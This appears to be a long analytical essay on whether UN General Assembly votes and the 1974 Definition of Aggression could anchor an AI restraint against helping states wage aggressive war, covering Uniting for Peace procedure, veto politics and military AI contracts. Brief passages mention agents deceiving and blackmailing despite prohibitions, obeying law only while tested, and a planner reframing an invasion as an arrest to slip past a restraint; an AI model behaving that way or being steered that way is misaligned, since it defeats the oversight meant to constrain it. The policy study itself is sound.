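# UN General Assembly Votes as a Test of Aggression for AI Systems

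## Why an AI restraint would need an outside judge of aggression

A war of aggression is an armed attack by one state on another that international law does not permit. The UN Charter has forbidden such wars since 1945. The UN Security Council and General Assembly can say publicly that a state has started one.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, since 2024. By January 2026, the terms of use for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A state-deployed AI, meaning one that carries out tasks for a government, could have a restraint that makes it decline to help with aggression but do its other work as ordered.

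The system would need a source for its view of what counts as aggression. The nearest one is the government giving the orders, but governments hardly ever describe their own wars as unlawful. They say they are defending themselves or enforcing the law, so an AI that took its government's word would almost never refuse. To be effective, the restraint needs an anchor, an outside source whose judgment the AI adopts instead of the government's. A vote of the General Assembly is one candidate.

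### What the Charter forbids, and who can say that a state has done it

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any other state. The Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or when a state acts under Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Allies may join in the defence. The defending state must report its actions to the Council at once, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

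The same missile strike can be a crime or a defence depending on what came before it. Lawyers also disagree about how early the right to self-defence begins, especially whether a state may strike first when it sees an attack coming. The government that struck usually holds the evidence about whether an attack was coming.

Article 39 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for determining whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and for recommending or ordering a response. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 39, so a permanent member can block a finding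 against itself. An AI restraint that depended on the Council's finding would therefore bind the agents of most countries but not those of the five permanent members or any other country they chose to protect. The companies that build the most capable models are based in two of the five, the United States and China.

Each of the General Assembly's 193 member states has one vote, and none has a veto. A resolution on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions and absences are not counted.

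### A government describes its own operation

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela, seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. At a Security Council meeting two days later, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, called this a "surgical law enforcement operation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to a United Nations account of the meeting, he argued that Maduro was not a legitimate head of state after the disputed 2024 election, that the operation was necessary to combat drug trafficking and organised crime, and that it served indictments that had existed for decades. He cited the precedent of Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian leader whom US forces seized after invading Panama in 1989.

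Truthout reported an observation by Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, that Waltz did not rely on Article 51. This matters for the design of a restraint because a government that pleads self-defence admits that it used force and says that an exception covers it. Waltz instead claimed law enforcement and argued that there was "no war against Venezuela or its people". If a planner had asked for help with the raid from an AI agent instructed to refuse wars of aggression, the planner would have described the task as the arrest of an indicted fugitive, and nothing in the request would have matched the instruction.

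Others in the room saw the operation differently. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres restated the Charter's ban on force and said he was deeply concerned that the military action had not respected international law. Venezuela's representative objected more generally that no state can make itself "judge, party and executor" of the world order, in the wording of the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2026). Neither statement was a finding by a UN body. The United States could veto such a finding in the Security Council, and the General Assembly has not voted on the operation.

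### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Two recent proposals describe AI agents that would refuse unlawful government orders. In both, an agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out a long task with little further direction.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or body that instructs it, only within the law. Given an order, the agent would find the laws that apply, interpret them as a lawyer would, consult a human lawyer in hard cases, and refuse if the order would break them. Older schemes tried to translate a few legal rules into computer code, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is unnecessary now that language models can read statutes directly. They want to prevent the "AI henchman", an agent that is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever the gain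 outweighs the risk of trouble for its principal.

They care most that agents obey core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they are open to letting an agent run some legal risk rather than requiring it to obey every regulation. They are firmest about agents that exercise government power. Immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from being sued, so the threat of liability, which might keep a company's agent in line, does little there. Government employees also sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with agents that would obey such orders would lose that check without anyone having voted to remove it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter essay by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), concludes that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any of their power.

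Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply the idea to relations between states in *Treaty-Following AI*. Their agent follows its principal's instructions except where an action would breach the text of a designated treaty. They too worry most about agents that states deploy. They argue that a "loyal-but-lawless" agent would make treaty violations more likely than a human official would, because it has no moral reluctance to overcome, is less likely to leak to the press, and need not fear foreign sanctions, a criminal trial or the end of a career. It may also be better at hiding what it did and for whom. They cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated a task to a machine, and machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

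One argument for the restraint is that even a self-interested government should want it. If a government's AI agent breaks a treaty on its own initiative because the breach looks useful, other states cannot tell whether the government ordered it, and they will tend to assume it did. A government that means to keep its word then has no way to prove it. If other states can see that the agent is unable to breach the treaty, both sides avoid this problem and need fewer inspectors.

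Maas and Olasunkanmi limit their argument to treaties that states would write specifically to guide AI systems, which they call AI-guiding treaties, and leave a state's other international obligations to later work. They reason that if the scheme fails in this narrow setting, it will also fail in the wider one. The UN Charter falls outside their argument because it was not drafted in 1945 for AI systems to apply. An AI-guiding treaty could also have its own rules of interpretation and its own tribunal, both of which they discuss. For aggression, the closest the Charter comes to a tribunal is the Security Council, where the permanent members hold a veto.

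Training a model on the laws of war would not give it a test for aggression. Scale AI, a data company, has marketed a model named Defense Llama as trained on international humanitarian law. That law governs how armies fight, including whom they may target, and applies to both sides equally. A model could therefore comply fully with it while planning an invasion.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, concludes that the legal half of the proposal is feasible but doubts that such obedience would last. Experiments have shown capable agents deceiving and blackmailing despite explicit prohibitions, and an agent might follow the law while being tested and drop it once oversight weakens. Choosing a different anchor would not fix this. A second criticism bears more directly on aggression. An agent that follows the letter of a law may look for the nearest permitted way around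 it, such as calling an invasion an arrest, while an agent that follows the spirit needs the kind of moral judgment that the law was supposed to replace. O'Keefe and colleagues list among their open questions how an agent should work out its obligations when the law is uncertain. For a government at war, the law is nearly always uncertain, or its lawyers will claim that it is.

### Whose reading of "lawful"

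Military AI contracts already depend on the word "lawful". On 9 January 2026, six days after the Venezuela operation, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the US Department of Defense (which now uses the name Department of War) issued an AI strategy to senior Pentagon leaders (Department of War, 2026). It directs officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". It does not define "lawful". Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean the same legal standard that the Department applies to force in general. On that reading, the Department's own lawyers decide which uses of AI are lawful.

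The clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) are more specific, but on other subjects. They allow use for "all lawful purposes" and cite particular authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. All of these are American, most concern surveillance, and the UN Charter is not included. One could argue that "applicable law" covers the Charter, because the United States ratified it, but the published clauses do not specify who would decide. OpenAI has some leverage because it runs its own safety software in the cloud, keeps cleared staff involved, and can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. It also says that later changes to surveillance and autonomous-weapons law would not loosen the contract. Its stated red lines cover domestic surveillance,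 autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but not the lawfulness of a war.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions in favour of "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended the surveillance restriction by objecting to "lawful" as the standard. He argued that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. Amodei claimed no say over the choice of wars. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

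Even so, the Department treated the refusal as an attempt to take command. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He then publicly accused the company of trying to seize one and directed the Department to designate it a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In an internal memorandum, the Department objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, although Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

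According to the same court order, Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, enforce its usage policy by technical means, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A restraint meant to hold in wartime therefore has to be built into the model or the software around it.

The courts have not settled whose interpretation of the law governs. In August 2026 the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but noted that the Department of War may choose any vendor it likes. In September a federal appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case under a different statute, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. US courts have generally avoided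 ruling on whether a war is lawful because they consider it a political question. In practice, the government interprets the law for itself, and a vendor that disagrees can decline to do business with it.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems cannot reasonably expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument against a company deciding case by case, but it assumes that the operations are lawful, which is what is in dispute when the charge is aggression.

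### What a vote would add

The idea of using Assembly votes to trigger refusal combines elements of these proposals. In the simplest version, the agent works normally until the Assembly adopts a resolution stating that a named state has committed aggression or used force unlawfully. The agent then refuses to help that state with that war.

There is a case for letting the agent read the Charter for itself. O'Keefe and colleagues' whole argument depends on models being able to reason about legal texts, and an agent could do so in the first hour of a war, before any Assembly vote. A model given Article 2(4) and a day's news reports would probably have doubted Waltz's account of Venezuela.

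But an agent inside a military system relies on what its government tells it as well as on news reports, and a claim of self-defence depends on facts such as who fired first. A government that wants the agent's help can lie about those facts, but it cannot change how 193 states voted by rewording its request. The vote is also public, so a neighbouring state can check whether the restraint has been triggered. It could not check a legal opinion that a model formed in private from classified evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi want a treaty text to allow the same kind of outside check.

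Thayer's objection still applies, since the Assembly's members are no more accountable to American voters than Anthropic is. The best reply is that the United States consented to the ban on force when it ratified the Charter. But it did not agree that the Assembly's findings would bind its armed forces, and most Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

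The restraint could come from a government, as a commitment to other states like the one Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine for their treaties. A government that does not expect to commit aggression would give up little by adopting it, but one planning a war would have no incentive to do so. A developer could also build the restraint in on its own, but in the United States it would then be offering the Pentagon the kind of model that officials are told not to use under the January strategy.

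## How the Assembly takes up a war when the Security Council is blocked

An agent that refuses only after an Assembly vote depends on the Assembly holding one. The Assembly can discuss a war whenever it is in session, and it also has a special procedure for wars on which a veto has blocked the Security Council. In September 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed two Council drafts on the Korean War, according to *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013), by the research group Security Council Report. The Assembly responded on 3 November by creating the procedure in Resolution 377 A (V), which diplomats call Uniting for Peace.

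The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) sets two conditions. The Security Council must have failed in its primary responsibility for peace "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members", and there must appear to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly "shall" then consider the matter immediately, with a view to recommending collective measures to its members, including the use of armed force.

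The Uniting for Peace resolution does not require the Assembly to name an aggressor. *Uniting for Peace* (2024), a United Nations University handbook chapter on the procedure, recounts that when India and Pakistan fought over East Pakistan in 1971, the Assembly recommended a ceasefire and cooperation on refugees. If enough members agree, they can add an Assembly determination, which is a statement in an adopted resolution that a named state has committed aggression or used force unlawfully.

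The preamble to the 1950 resolution calls for observation that would "ascertain the facts and expose aggressors", and the resolution set up a fourteen-member Peace Observation Commission that could send observers to a tense area if the state there agreed. The rules for an emergency session include no fact-finding stage, so governments vote on what they already know or believe.

### A draft fails in the Council

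Russia announced its invasion of Ukraine during an emergency Council meeting on the night of 23 February 2022 in New York, when it was early on 24 February in Ukraine. On 25 February the Council voted on a draft from Albania and the United States that deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) and told Russia to withdraw. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* records eleven votes in favour, abstentions by China, India and the United Arab Emirates, and one vote against, from Russia, which vetoed the draft. The US ambassador said at the meeting that the matter would go to the Assembly.

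Within hours, an AI system could observe the draft's text, its sponsors and each member's vote. Eleven of the fifteen members supported the draft, which contained the kind of finding meant to trigger the restraint. A cautious designer might let such a draft put the agent on alert.

A veto alone is a much weaker signal. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, lists twenty occasions between May 2022 and April 2026 when a permanent member cast a veto, and several had nothing to do with an invasion. In April 2024 the United States vetoed the admission of a new UN member. In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a text demanding that Iran stop attacking commercial ships around the Strait of Hormuz, so treating the vetoing states as the suspects would have meant suspecting the wrong states.

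The process can also stop before a veto, because someone has to put a draft to the vote. Gaston's list contains no veto over the US operation in Venezuela, for example. Even repeated vetoes may not lead anyone to use the procedure. United Nations University's chapter gives the example of Syria, where vetoes have blocked drafts since 2011 without anyone invoking Uniting for Peace.

A veto is not strictly necessary. In 1967, after the Six-Day War began, a Soviet draft resolution failed because it got fewer than nine votes, and the Assembly still met in emergency session. Most scholars accept the threat of a veto as "lack of unanimity", though some insist on an actual veto. An AI system could not reliably detect a threat that diplomats make in private, so its rule would work better if it were based on the next step, the request for an emergency session.

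### The request for a session

If the Assembly is not already sitting, Uniting for Peace allows it to meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. The 1950 text let "any seven members" of the Security Council, which then had eleven, make the request. The number has been nine since the Council grew to fifteen members in 1965. A majority of UN members, currently 97 of 193, can also make the request.

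No permanent member can veto the Council's request to the Assembly. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any nine votes are enough to pass a procedural decision, and the veto applies only to other decisions. The request counts as procedural because it settles which body will discuss the war, without judging the war or requiring any state to act.

A permanent member can vote against referring a war to the General Assembly, but it cannot veto the referral. France and the United Kingdom opposed the referral on Suez in 1956, and the Soviet Union opposed those on Hungary in 1956, the Congo in 1960 and Afghanistan in 1980. All four passed. On 27 February 2022, the Council adopted Resolution 2623 on Ukraine, its first such referral since 1982. Every member voted as it had two days earlier, but this time Russia's vote against did not count as a veto. Russia's ambassador objected that any attempt to get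 around the veto undermined the Charter, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

Finding nine votes in the Council has been harder for some than for others. United Nations University counts twelve uses of the procedure, of which eight began in the Council and four with the wider membership. Security Council Report found that, among the earlier uses, all but two of the Council's referrals followed Soviet vetoes, while every request from the membership concerned a situation that embarrassed France, the United Kingdom or the United States. The two exceptions were Suez and Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, so the Council can still refer a war after a Western veto. But a designer concerned with American, British or French agents can expect to need a request from a majority of members more often.

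That route may be slower. One state writes to the Secretary-General, who under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* must poll the others by "the most expeditious means of communication available". The 24 hours begin only when a majority has agreed. The rule gives members thirty days to reply to a request for an ordinary special session, and it also covers emergency sessions. Qatar used this route to call the tenth emergency session in 1997, as Senegal and Zimbabwe had for the seventh and eighth.

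A machine can easily detect a request for an emergency session. The UN's online library offers its record of the Security Council's *Resolution 2623 (2022)* in several machine-readable formats, along with the vote count. But a request shows only that enough states want to discuss the war, so an agent that stopped work at this point would be acting on an accusation.

### From the opening to the vote

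The eleventh emergency special session opened at 10:05 a.m. on 28 February 2022, eighteen hours after the Council meeting ended. The rules required the Secretary-General to give members at least twelve hours' notice.

An emergency session meets only in plenary, with all members together, and considers its subject without first sending it to a committee. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Eleventh Emergency Special session, 1st plenary meeting* (2022), shows that the president dealt with the preliminaries quickly. The Assembly accepted the credentials it had already approved for its regular session. It also let the Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe and Somalia vote even though they were behind on their dues. The agenda item was a letter that Ukraine had sent to the Council on 28 February 2014, after Russia's first intervention. Its title did not mention an invasion, so a program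 that searched agenda titles for new wars could have missed this one.

Any member can submit a draft, alone or with co-sponsors. Under the same *Rules of Procedure*, delegations should normally have copies by the day before the vote. The draft and its sponsors give an early sign of how the vote will go. France told the Council that 82 states had co-sponsored the text Russia vetoed, which suggested that a similar one would get many votes in the Assembly.

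The Assembly can still change a draft or drop it before the final vote. A member may move to adjourn the debate, and a simple majority can then end it without a vote on the substance. A member may also ask for a separate vote on part of a text, so the Assembly can reject a paragraph that finds aggression and still adopt the rest of the resolution. The Assembly votes on amendments before it votes on the draft. In February 2025 the United States submitted a short text on Ukraine called "The path to peace", and the Assembly adopted three amendments to it before adopting the text itself. If a rule let an AI system act on a draft, the system might act on words that the Assembly was about to remove.

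Because the two-thirds rule ignores abstentions, the result depends only on the number of votes in favour, *Y*, and the number against, *N*. The condition is

*Y* ≥ ⅔ (*Y* + *N*), which simplifies to *Y* ≥ 2*N*.

A resolution passes if it has at least twice as many votes in favour as against, however many states abstain. More than half of the members must be present for any decision, but they need not take a side. On 24 February 2026, the Assembly called for a ceasefire in Ukraine by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*, 2026). With 12 votes against, 24 in favour would have been enough. If abstentions had counted, the resolution would have needed 114 and failed. A state that wants to stop a resolution therefore has to persuade others to vote no, since persuading them to abstain helps only if they would otherwise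 have voted yes.

On 2 March 2022, after three days of speeches, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to adopt Resolution ES-11/1, which deplored Russia's aggression, according to Ukrinform's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution calling on Russia to immediately withdraw forces*. The vote came six days after the invasion began and five days after the veto.

Only the adopted text can contain an Assembly determination. A rule would need to specify which document proves adoption. UN press releases appear quickly but carry a notice that they are not an official record. Official transcripts can be very late. The transcript of a debate held on 1 October 2025 was still unavailable when Gaston's brief came out in September 2026. The resolution itself and the recorded vote are better choices, but the Assembly sometimes adopts resolutions without a vote, and a rule that required a tally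 would miss those.

### Open sessions and regular sessions

On 2 March, the Assembly adjourned the eleventh emergency session "temporarily" and authorised its president to resume it when member states asked. It has done this with emergency sessions since the seventh, which began in 1980. The tenth, on East Jerusalem and the occupied Palestinian territory, has been open since 1997.

Resuming a session is far easier than starting one because it doesn't require a new veto, nine votes in the Council or a majority of members. The UN General Assembly's *Eleventh Emergency Special Session* lists 22 states that asked for the resumption of March 2022, but a request from Albania and Ukraine was enough that October. Russia vetoed another draft on Ukraine on 30 September, and the Assembly met on 10 October and adopted its own resolution on the 12th. By the end of February 2026, the session had produced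 ten resolutions. The tenth emergency special session has worked in much the same way. In October 2023, the Assembly resumed it the day after the second of two vetoes on Gaza.

But each open session covers only its own subject. If Russia attacked a different neighbour, or the United States attacked Venezuela again, a new emergency session would need the support of nine Council members or 97 states. So an AI restraint based on these votes would probably respond sooner to a new offensive in Ukraine or Gaza than to a new war elsewhere.

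The other route is to table a draft in a regular session that is already under way, without using Uniting for Peace. In the UN's first three decades, the Assembly met only from mid-September to mid-December, so the 24-hour rule was important for the other nine months. In 1971 the Council referred the India–Pakistan war to the Assembly, but the Assembly was already sitting and dealt with it under an existing item. A regular session normally waits for a committee's report before deciding, though the Assembly can waive this. The two-thirds requirement is the same.

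In July 2024 the Assembly demanded that Russia immediately cease its aggression against Ukraine. The eleventh emergency session was then adjourned, and the demand came in a resolution on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear facilities, as UN News' *General Assembly demands immediate end to Russian aggression in Ukraine* reported. A system that monitored only emergency sessions would have missed it, and one that classified resolutions by title would probably have filed it under nuclear safety. The rule has to cover every resolution the Assembly adopts, and the system has to read each in full.

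### A debate after every veto

Since 26 April 2022, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), better known as the veto initiative, has required the Assembly's president to call a formal meeting within ten working days of any veto. Members debate the situation that the vetoed draft concerned, unless an emergency special session is already meeting on it. Liechtenstein proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Its 83 co-sponsors included France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

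This debate is convenient for an AI system because it has a fixed trigger and a deadline, but it does not end in a finding. Members make speeches, and the Assembly president's office writes an informal summary, which since 2025 is also supposed to include recommendations for action. For the Assembly to make a determination, a state would still have to submit a draft resolution and win a two-thirds majority.

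Member states often debate a veto without taking further action. Of the twenty occasions on Gaston's list, fourteen led to a veto debate and the other six were taken up in an emergency session that was already open. The Assembly held two of the debates in its 2025–26 session, on Gaza and on the Strait of Hormuz, and neither led to a resolution. In the Hormuz debate, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had openly encouraged members to submit drafts. Many speakers complained of a "missed opportunity", and Gaston suggests that the Assembly may have been partly responsible for it. On 1 October 2026, members met to discuss a veto by China and Russia over a sanctions panel on Iran. Baerbock's successor, Khalilur Rahman, said that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this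 time on Iran* (2026).

An agent could use the debate as a reminder to check for new drafts. It could also try to judge the mood from the speeches, but then it would be relying on its own assessment, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The limit in Article 12

Article 12 of the Charter limits what the Assembly may do by any of these routes. While the Council is exercising its functions on a dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make a recommendation about it unless the Council requests one. Debate is still allowed, so the veto initiative does not conflict with the article. A resolution that makes a recommendation might. On a strict reading, the article would bar the Assembly from making recommendations on many wars, since the Council can keep an item on its agenda for years.

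In the early years states took the restriction in Article 12 seriously. After China intervened in Korea and the Soviet Union cast a third veto, the Council removed Korea from its agenda. This was also a procedural step, so no veto could stop it, and it left the Assembly free to adopt a resolution on the intervention in February 1951. Uniting for Peace rests on the related idea that a Council blocked by a veto is failing to exercise its functions. When the Council itself refers a war to the Assembly, it has arguably also made the request that Article 12 requires.

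Over time the two bodies began dealing with the same conflicts in parallel, whether or not the Council had finished. The International Court of Justice considered this practice in 2004, after the Assembly asked for its opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Some states objected that the Assembly should not take up a matter that was before the Council. In its opinion, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall*, the Court found that the Assembly had not exceeded its competence under Article 12. It also found nothing improper in resuming the tenth emergency session, even while a regular session was in progress. Gaston now describes parallel consideration as "accepted practice". The Assembly is still limited by the Court's 1962 holding that measures requiring coercion belong to the Council.

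An AI model that applied the Charter without accounting for the Assembly's practice might wrongly conclude that the Assembly's resolution was invalid because Ukraine was still on the Council's agenda. A condemned government would have good reason to suggest that reading to it. The designers of a restraint could prevent this error by telling the agent to treat a resolution's adoption as settling whether the Assembly was competent to adopt it. The Assembly's rules support this approach because they require a vote on any challenge to its competence to adopt a proposal before the vote on the proposal itself. Any text the Assembly adopts has therefore either survived such a challenge or never faced one.

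## What the 1974 definition of aggression gives a machine to apply

An agent that waits for an Assembly vote lets states decide what counts as aggression. It could instead apply the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted on 14 December 1974 as an annex to Resolution 3314 (XXIX). The definition has eight short articles, which a language model could compare with the news on the first day of a war.

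States took decades to agree on those articles. The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1950, but the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, could not agree on one, and its rapporteur thought that aggression was by nature impossible to define. Three special committees of the Assembly also failed. A fourth, with 35 members, began work after 1967 and finished in 1974, and the Assembly adopted its text without a vote. In *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 note for the UN's legal library, Wilmshurst attributes the delay partly to the Cold War and partly to a worry that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete. The negotiators ended several disputes with wording that each side could read in its own way, so a machine applying the definition has to choose a reading.

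### First use and the presumption of aggression

Under Article 1, aggression is a state's use of armed force against the "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence" of another state, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. Most of this wording comes from Article 2(4) of the Charter, but the definition omits that article's ban on threats. Many states also wanted to include economic exploitation and political coercion, according to Benjamin Ferencz, a lawyer who had worked on the Nuremberg trials (*The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression*). Leaving these out makes the definition easier for a machine to apply, because armed force usually leaves physical evidence. Under a note to the article, the term "State" does not depend on recognition or UN membership, so a government cannot exclude a neighbour from the definition by refusing to recognise it.

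Under the first-use presumption in Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression. The Soviet Union wanted to treat whoever struck first as the aggressor. The United States and the United Kingdom replied that it was often hard to tell who had struck first, that intentions mattered, and that in the atomic age a state could not be expected to wait for its own destruction. As a compromise, first use counts as such evidence only if it was "in contravention of the Charter". An AI system could often work out from radar tracks and satellite images who fired first, but the two governments are usually arguing about whether the shot breached the Charter.

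Delegates also disagreed about what "prima facie" meant. Ferencz reports that many took the act to be aggression unless someone rebutted the conclusion, while states with a common-law tradition thought it raised only a suspicion until the Security Council made a finding. An agent working for the state that fired first should stop under the first reading, but under the second it should carry on until the Council decides. A permanent member can veto any finding against itself.

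Article 2 names only the Council as able to set the presumption aside. The Council may conclude that a finding of aggression would not be justified in the light of "other relevant circumstances", including that the acts or their consequences were not grave enough. If the presumption holds until rebutted, the veto has the reverse of its usual effect. A permanent member can block a resolution condemning it, but a resolution clearing it would need nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members, so a deadlock would leave the presumption in place. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) view that a state using force in self-defence bears the burden of justifying it. But the agent would still have to decide for itself that the force breached the Charter before the presumption could arise.

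### The listed acts

Article 3 lists seven kinds of act that qualify as aggression with or without a declaration of war. It is the part of the definition most like a checklist, though applying each item takes some judgment.

| Article 3 | Act | What a system could observe | What it would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it as a result, or annexing it by force | Troops crossing a border | Whether the other government consented; whose territory it is |
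| (b) | Bombarding another state's territory or using any weapon against it | Strikes and launch points | Whether the strike answers an earlier attack |
| (c) | Blockading another state's ports or coasts | Notices to mariners, ships turned back | Whether the measure amounts to a blockade; whether it is self-defence |
| (d) | Attacking another state's forces, or its "marine and air fleets" | Ships and aircraft hit, and their flags | Whether one merchant ship is a fleet |
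| (e) | Using troops based abroad in breach of the agreement with the host, or keeping them there after it ends | Troop locations, published end dates | What an unpublished agreement allows |
| (f) | Allowing another state to use one's territory for aggression against a third | Launch sites, troops leaving the host's territory | Whether the host agreed; whether the other state's act was aggression |
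| (g) | Sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out grave attacks, or "substantial involvement" in this | The group's attacks | Who sent the group; how grave the attacks were; what is substantial |

Armed bands were among the hardest subjects to negotiate. Earlier drafts covered organising and supporting such groups. The final text narrowed this to sending them, but added "substantial involvement". In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that this item reflects customary international law, which binds states through their general practice. The Court also distinguished an armed attack from giving a rebel group weapons or logistical support, which may still be unlawful. An AI system could not distinguish the two if its only information were that a group had foreign rifles.

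The definition's list of acts improves on an instruction to refuse "wars of aggression". A planner could have got around that instruction in Venezuela by calling the raid an arrest. Under Article 3(a), the agent would look for an attack by a state's armed forces on another state's territory, and the raid was such an attack.

But the list in Article 3 applies "subject to" Article 2, and an agent that treated the list as the whole test would often refuse to help victims of aggression. Ukraine's missile strikes on Russia fit item (b), and its 2024 advance into the Kursk region fits item (a). The agent would have wrongly refused to help with either, though both were part of Ukraine's defence against an invasion.

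An operation that matches nothing on the list can still be aggression, because Article 4 says the list is not exhaustive and lets the Security Council find that other acts qualify. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid does not clearly fit anything on the 1974 list, although a lawyer might call it a use of "any weapons". Only the Council can add to the list under Article 4, so an agent that extended it by analogy would be taking on still more of the Council's role.

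### Excuses, self-defence and liberation

Article 5 rules out any political, economic, military or other justification for aggression. Some delegations thought this a truism, because "aggression" already means unlawful force, but an agent could still apply it. If a government says that it is fighting drug trafficking, correcting a stolen election or recovering historic land, the agent could set that reason aside and ask only whether the Charter permits the force. The same article calls a "war of aggression" a crime, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court later used the 1974 list in defining the crime of aggression, for which individual leaders can stand trial.

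Article 6 leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged. Many smaller states thought that only an armed attack could justify self-defence, while some large Western states thought that the right also covered indirect aggression. The negotiators avoided the argument by borrowing neutral words from an earlier declaration. An agent therefore cannot use the definition to determine how close an attack must be before a state may strike first.

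Article 7 protects the right of peoples "forcibly deprived" of self-determination, particularly under colonial and racist regimes, to struggle for it and to receive support. Western governments concluded that this did not authorise unrestrained violence, while supporters of liberation movements concluded that it permitted any force, and any help, against alien rule. A government that sends fighters across a border could cite Article 7 in answer to a charge under Article 3(g), and both sides could point to what their delegates said in 1974. Article 8 requires each provision to be read in the context of the others, so a designer cannot use the list of acts in Article 3 without the rest of the definition.

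### Russia and Belarus in February 2022

The observable elements of Russia's invasion were clear within hours. *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine* (Corten and Koutroulis, 2023) describes troops entering from the Donbas in the east, Belarus in the north and occupied Crimea in the south, and missiles hitting cities as far west as Lviv. One state had used armed force on another's territory, so Articles 1, 3(a) and 3(b) were met. An invasion on several fronts was also clearly of sufficient gravity.

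The next question is whether Russia was the first to use force in breach of the Charter. In its *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), the Russian Federation told the UN that it was acting in self-defence under Article 51. It argued in part that it was defending Donetsk and Luhansk, separatist regions it had recognised as states three days earlier. If they were states, and Ukraine had been attacking them since 2014, Russia could say that Ukraine had used force first.

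Corten and Koutroulis answer that the two regions were not states, because what power they had came from massive Russian support. They also cite the note to Article 1, which they read as preventing a government from using its own recognition of a state to justify force. They admit that the drafters had the reverse problem in mind and wrote the note to protect unrecognised states such as Israel and East Germany. The note might even help Russia if a model applied it literally, because Donetsk would not need anyone's recognition to count as a state. The model would still have to judge whether Donetsk was independent, which would require information about how the separatists had come to power.

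Russia also pointed to a threat from NATO and Ukraine. In the Lieber Institute's *Russia's "Special Military Operation" and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense* (2022), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt tested this claim against three standards for anticipating an attack. The strictest allows force only when the enemy has already launched its attack. A more traditional one also allows it when an attack is imminent, as when armies are visibly mobilising. The loosest, which has gained support since 2002, lets a state use its last opportunity to defend itself against an enemy that has decided to attack. Russia's claim failed all three, because NATO did not have the forces in place and there was no sign that it had decided to attack. This suggests that an agent does not have to choose between serious readings of the law when a claim fails under all of them.

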